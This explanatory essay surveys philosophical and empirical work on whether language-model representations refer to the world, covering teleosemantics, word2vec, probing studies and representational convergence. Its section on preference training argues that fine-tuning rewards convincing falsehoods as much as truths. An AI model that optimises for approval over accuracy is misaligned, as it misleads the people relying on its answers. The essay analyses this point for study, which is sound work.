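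Language models represent words as vectors, or lists of numbers. These are less arbitrary than a dictionary's symbols because words used in similar ways get similar vectors, but they still seem to relate only to one another. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask in *The Vector Grounding Problem* how these vectors could refer to anything outside language.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two castaways on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow others. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so its signal for "coconut" does not seem to refer to coconuts, even when it fits the conversation.

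Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually give itself away, for example when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now answer such questions well, so Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a version in which the castaways never notice the octopus. In this version the octopus is clearly skilled, but its signals might still get their meaning only from the castaways.

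Harnad proposed connecting symbols with sensory representations, such as the word "dog" with an image of a dog. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this connects one representation with another, and the image then needs its own connection to dogs. For the same reason, they doubt that training on pictures is enough to provide that connection. CLIP learns to match photographs with captions, but its training rewards only correct matches, whatever the photographs show.

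One proposal, drawn from teleosemantics, is that an internal state refers to a thing in the world only if it carries information about that thing and has a history that gives it the function of carrying that information. Its proponents think language models can easily meet the information condition, because people with experience of the world wrote their training texts. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts still refer to it because they learned about it from others.

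In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) points out that people often write about absent, past or fictional things, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. But this matters less for general facts. Texts that describe coconuts as hard do so largely because coconuts are hard, even if the writers had none in front of them.

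### Approval and truth

The condition about history is harder to meet, because a model's basic training rewards it for predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière respond mainly by pointing to later training, in which people compare a model's answers. If judges always prefer the more accurate of two answers, training makes accurate answers more likely and increases the influence of internal states that help the model get facts right. They argue that those states thereby acquire the function of tracking the facts. Whether this counts as selection depends on the theory of functions, but on Shea's theory, learning from feedback is enough.

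One training method they discuss, direct preference optimisation, makes it easy to see what the judges contribute. In its standard form, the loss for one pair of answers is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right]\right)$$

where $y_+$ is the answer the judge preferred, $y_-$ is the other answer, $\pi$ is the model's current probability for an answer, $\pi_0$ is its probability before this training, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. Before training, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the preferred answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the other's from 0.4 to 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, the loss falls to 0.22.

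The loss would fall by the same amount if the preferred answer were false, because the facts can affect the loss only through the judge's choice.

| Answer | Effect of training | If the function is to win approval | If the function is to be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, preferred | More likely | Success | Success |
| False, preferred | More likely | Success | Failure |
| True, not preferred | Less likely | Failure | Success |
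| False, not preferred | Less likely | Failure | Failure |

The middle rows support approval as the success condition. A pellet that looks exactly like a fly has never fed a frog, so such pellets do not help to explain why frogs snap. But a convincing falsehood earns a model the same reward as a truth. In this respect, approval plays the same role for the model as food does for the frog.

One reply is that judges approve answers because of the facts. If Canberra were not Australia's capital, careful judges would not prefer answers that say it is. The facts therefore help explain the training, because they explain the approval. Williams takes this view, arguing that fine-tuning selects against inappropriate answers because of what they mean. This is convincing where judges check the answers, but less so where they share a mistake. Some training replaces judges with automatic checks, such as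 running the code a model has written. The reward then depends on how the code behaves, whatever anyone believes about it, but most questions have no such check.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) accepts that fine-tuning changes what a model's features represent, but argues that the features come to represent human beliefs instead of the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, likewise argues that a language model only inherits its connection to the world from people. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues instead that a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have defined.

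Even if success for a model means winning approval, its features need not all be about approval. A frog succeeds by getting food, but it may do so by representing where a fly is. Similarly, a model could win approval by representing which city is the capital. Judges' beliefs match the facts on most questions, so the cases where they differ are the most useful for telling which of the two a feature represents. If a feature follows the judges' shared mistakes, that is evidence that it represents their beliefs rather than the facts.

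The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too minor to determine whether a model's states have content, since models are impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that content and ability are separate, and that simple organisms can have states with content. But fine-tuning often leaves a model's features nearly unchanged. It would then have to give existing features a new function by changing their influence, as reward does in Dretske's account of the rat.

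Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept a strange consequence of explaining reference by a model's training history. Suppose one model is trained to predict text and then fine-tuned, while another, trained only to predict text, happens to end up with identical weights. Any features that refer to the world because of fine-tuning would do so only in the first model. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues for an alternative to such history-based theories.

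### Prediction alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that predicting text can sometimes be enough. The same fact can be expressed in many ways. Suppose 200 countries each have one capital, and 500 sentence patterns mention a country's capital. A model could memorise all 100,000 sentences, or store the 200 pairs and the 500 patterns. The second option takes much less space and also covers sentences that were not in the training data. Training could therefore favour states that track the capitals.

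Othello-GPT learned to track the board from lists of moves, and it uses the tracked board to predict the next move. A list of Othello moves determines the board completely, so it can't describe the board wrongly, but ordinary text often contains factual errors. Suppose that 60% of the texts a model learns from continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 40% with "Sydney". The average loss is lowest, at 0.67, if the model gives the two cities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If it gave "Canberra" 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01, the loss would be 1.85. This loss doesn't reward the model for giving the true answer more often than people do.

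To make the same point, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital but would correctly predict what people write. Since training rewarded only prediction, Williams concludes that prediction is the task of a model without fine-tuning.

Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to areas where the text gives the right kind of signal. They also suggest that a prompt can create a task about the world without further training. For example, a prompt could pair several colour names with their red, green and blue values, then ask for the values of another colour. The right answer depends on the colour itself, though the model has only words and numbers.

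### What word2vec's vectors are about

It is easier to say what a feature is about in word2vec, a much simpler system that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. Word2vec learns one vector per word by predicting the words around it. *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) explains the central idea that training raises the dot product of the vectors for a word and a context it occurs in, and lowers it for unsuitable pairs.

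1. Give every word two random vectors, $v$ for when it is the central word and $u$ for when it is a neighbour.
2. Take a word from the text, such as "cat", and a real neighbour, such as "purred". Also draw a word at random, such as "senate".
3. Change the vectors to lower the loss

$$L = -\log\sigma(v_{\text{cat}} \cdot u_{\text{purred}}) - \log\sigma(-v_{\text{cat}} \cdot u_{\text{senate}})$$

4. Repeat for the whole text, usually with several random words for each real neighbour.

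Suppose the vector for "cat" is (1, 0), while "purred" is (0.5, 0.5) and "senate" is (0.5, −0.5). The dot product of "cat" with each of the other two is 0.5, so it fits them equally well. A training step of size 1 that changes only the vector for "cat" moves it to about (0.88, 0.5). Its dot product with "purred" rises to 0.69, and that with "senate" falls to 0.19. If "kitten" also appears near "purred", training moves the vector for "kitten" in the same direction, which is why words with similar contexts get similar vectors.

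Over many steps, the dot product comes to reflect how often two words occur together. If "purred" is a real neighbour of "cat" $a$ times and a random draw for it $b$ times, their share of the loss is

$$-a\log\sigma(s) - b\log\sigma(-s)$$

where $s$ is the dot product. This is lowest at $s = \log(a/b)$. With 20 real occurrences and 5 random ones, the ideal dot product is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. In practice, the vectors have too few dimensions to fit every pair exactly.

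In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory (2026) applies consumer-based teleosemantics to a word embedding algorithm and argues that the vectors describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. This is plausible because the loss depends only on which words occur together. If the same texts about cats were all fiction and no cats had ever existed, the ideal vectors would be the same. Facts about cats affect the vectors by affecting what people write, but they add nothing to the explanation of why one vector predicts better than another.

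Mallory classes word vectors as pushmi-pullyu representations, Millikan's term for representations that describe something and direct behaviour at the same time. A beaver's tail slap, for example, signals danger and directs other beavers to dive. A word vector would describe a word's contexts and direct the prediction of its neighbours.

Mallory also argues that changes between vectors correspond to changes in what they represent, just as changes in a bee's dance correspond to changes in the location of nectar. A possible example comes from 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues took a language model's vector for "king", subtracted "man" and added "woman", and got roughly the vector for "queen". This may reflect knowledge of royalty, but it could also reflect a pattern in contexts, since the words around "king" and "queen" differ in many of the same ways as those around "man" and "woman".

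However, a network may not use a regular arrangement of its vectors. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, holds that a relation between vectors represents something only if an operation in the network uses that relation. Word2vec's training compares the vectors of central words with those of their neighbours, but never compares the central vectors of "cat" and "kitten" with each other. The closeness of those two vectors is useful to people who calculate it afterwards, but the network doesn't use it. A transformer's attention layers do compare activations with one another, so more of the relations between activations could represent something.

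Umeå University's abstract for a 2023 talk by Mallory presents word2vec as a simple starting point, without attention or fine-tuning. Current language models have both, so the conclusion that word2vec's vectors are about contexts doesn't necessarily apply to them.

### Maps that match the world

Williams considers whether features could be about things in the world because the relations among the features match the relations among those things. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues compared how language models arrange colour terms with how people perceive colours, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later used linear probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2.

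For Williams, as for Shea, a match alone isn't enough, because it may be a coincidence or a by-product of another match. For example, texts use "navy" and "turquoise" in similar ways partly because the colours are similar. A model that arranges colour words by how people use them would therefore also match the arrangement of the colours, even if only the word patterns helped it to predict text.

Williams sets two conditions: the network's later processing must be sensitive to the relation between the internal states, and its success must depend on how well that relation matches the relation in the world. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick provide some evidence that the first condition is met. They found that language models name a country's capital partly by adding a particular vector to their activations. When they took the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it while a model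 was processing "China", the model moved towards "Beijing". This often raised the right city's rank without making it the top answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

That experiment doesn't test whether success depends on the real capitals or on which names occur together. Separating the two requires cases where they differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to match the real capitals more closely, separately adjusting them to match how often names occur together, and comparing the effects on performance.

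A model without fine-tuning performs well when it predicts probable text, even if that text is false. Information about real capitals could still help it do this. A model that only associated Australia with Sydney would do badly at predicting reports from the Australian parliament, which sits in Canberra. Williams also imagines a model that first retrieves the correct capital and then changes the answer because the writer seems bad at geography. Such a model would have a feature about the world even though its task was only to predict text.

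A 2023 experiment comes close to the proposed test. Chen, Gan and others changed two models' activations so that a probe placed a city further from its real location, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. But Williams notes that the researchers scored the answers against the facts instead of against probable text, and did not make a similar change based on word patterns.

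### A robot that the text never shows

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) tests whether a network can learn what programs do from text alone. The paper uses a simple version of Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around an 8 × 8 grid. This version has five instructions: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

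A transformer with 350 million weights was trained on 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the final grids the program produced from them, but none of the grids in between. After training, the transformer received new pairs of grids and had to write a program that turned each starting grid into its result.

For the first half of training, the network's programs were repetitive and only about 10% were correct. At one point it answered every problem with the same program, which picked up a marker nine times. In the next quarter its programs became much more varied, but accuracy reached only 25%. Accuracy then rose to 92.4% by the end of training.

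Jin and Rinard trained probes to read three facts about the robot after each instruction: its direction, how far it had moved from its starting square, and whether it faced an obstacle. Probe accuracy was lowest in the third quarter of training, when the programs became more varied, and rose along with the network's accuracy in the final quarter. During the second half of training, the network's accuracy accounted for 82% to 90% of the variation in the probes' scores.

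The probes might have worked out the robot's position themselves from a record of the instructions in the activations. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions meant, calculated where the robot would have been under the new meanings, and trained new probes on the same activations. In one version, left and right turns swapped meanings. In another, every instruction got a different meaning, so that "turn right" meant "move". They reasoned that if the activations held only a record of the instructions, probes should be able to learn the new meanings just as well as the original ones.

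| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes did best with the original meanings, as expected if the network tracked the robot. The largest differences are hard to interpret because changing all the meanings also made the robot harder to follow, even from a perfect record of the instructions. Originally, the two marker instructions didn't affect the robot's position or direction, but after the change every instruction could affect one of them. Swapping left and right avoids this problem because the mirrored paths are equally complicated, so the smaller differences found there are better evidence that the network tracked the robot.

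The probes could also partly predict where the robot would be after instructions that the network had not yet written. Two steps ahead, the largest probe was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for assuming that nothing would change. One step ahead, the probe did worse than that assumption.

Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn the meaning of programs from tests, but only if its developers built in a way to interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard's network had no built-in way to do this, so their result counts against that restriction. But they did not change the robot's position as represented in the activations to see whether the network would write a different program, so the evidence that the network uses this information is only indirect. The training text also had a token for every square of the grids, whereas ordinary text never describes the world completely.

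### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can also make accurate predictions without learning the laws behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits well, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor, although a few examples should have been enough if it already used Newton's laws. The formula that best described these predictions made no physical sense, and the network applied different formulas to different parts of the data.

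Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test of how a network extends what it learns. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers randomly label each board 0 or 1, train the network on a few examples, and see how it labels other games. After many repetitions with different labels, they calculate

$$\text{respects states} = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{same board})$$
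$$\text{distinguishes states} = 1 - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{different boards})$$

A network that always answered 0 would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. A network that generalized from its labels based on the board would give the same answer to any two games that reached the same board, and often different answers to games that reached different boards.

Networks trained on Othello extended their labels to new boards mostly according to which moves were legal next, so two different boards with the same legal moves tended to get the same label. This is compatible with the evidence that Othello-GPT uses features of the board, because a network can compute the state of the board to make its predictions without relying on it for a new task. The test measures which information is easiest for further training to use.

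Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with gravity partly to the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token with a random starting vector, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. In the trained network, the best straight direction through the token vectors accounted for only about 86% of the variation in position, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clusters. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate when positions are represented so inaccurately.

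Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that small errors would not build up. What it learned then depended on how many earlier positions it could see. With many, it fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Johannes Kepler had done. With only the most recent ones, it developed representations of force. The reason is clear from Newton's laws. If $r_t$ is a planet's position, $g_t$ its acceleration due to gravity and $\Delta t$ a short time step, then

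$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + g_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

Two positions are enough to predict the next one if the network can calculate the acceleration, but without the acceleration they are too few to determine an ellipse.

So the facts a network tracks depend on its design and the form of its data, as well as on training it to predict. A network that fails to learn gravity could still have features that are about more than numbers in a sequence. Kepler correctly described the planets' paths as ellipses without knowing the law of gravity. Similarly, a feature that follows the shape of an orbit could be about the orbit if the network uses it to make its predictions.

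### Do models converge on reality?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues looked for evidence in the similarities between models. They found that as models get larger and better, their internal representations become more alike, even between image models and language models. They proposed that all these models are approximating the same underlying reality, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis.

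The comparison uses the similarities each model assigns to pairs of inputs. Suppose one model gives "cat" and "dog" a similarity of 0.9, "cat" and "car" 0.2, and "dog" and "car" 0.3. Another model, given photographs of the same things, assigns these pairs 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2. The two sets of similarities follow the same pattern, so the models are closely aligned.

Size alone can make such measures misleading. The similarity between two random lists of 10 numbers is typically about 0.3 above or below zero. For lists of 10,000 numbers, it is typically about 0.01. Two large random networks will therefore produce almost the same table of similarities, with ones where an input is compared with itself and values near zero everywhere else. If a measure counts the ones, the networks will appear closely aligned even though neither has learned anything.

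In a 2026 paper that Landau and Keren discuss, Gröger and colleagues showed that accidental correlations become more common as models grow. When they corrected for this, much of the reported alignment disappeared. Some local similarities remained, and they call this an "Aristotelian" form of convergence. It is weaker than the convergence originally hypothesized, but it is a real similarity that needs an explanation.

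Landau and Keren argue that even perfect alignment would not determine what the models represent. If researchers trained a hundred wolf classifiers on the same 20 photographs, the classifiers might all organise the photographs in the same way, but it would still be unclear whether they represented wolves or snow. Similarly, two language models could be alike because both track the world, or because both track the same patterns in human writing. Landau and Keren therefore consider the evidence compatible with a more modest claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

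Similarity between image models and language models is more informative, because an image model trained without captions has no word patterns to learn. Any structure it shares with a language model probably comes from the things that photographs show and texts describe, or from people's choices about what to photograph and write about. But on Williams's account, the language model's features are about those things only if the model's success depends on the features matching them. Comparing two models doesn't test this, and Landau and Keren recommend instead studying what particular activations do in a particular task.
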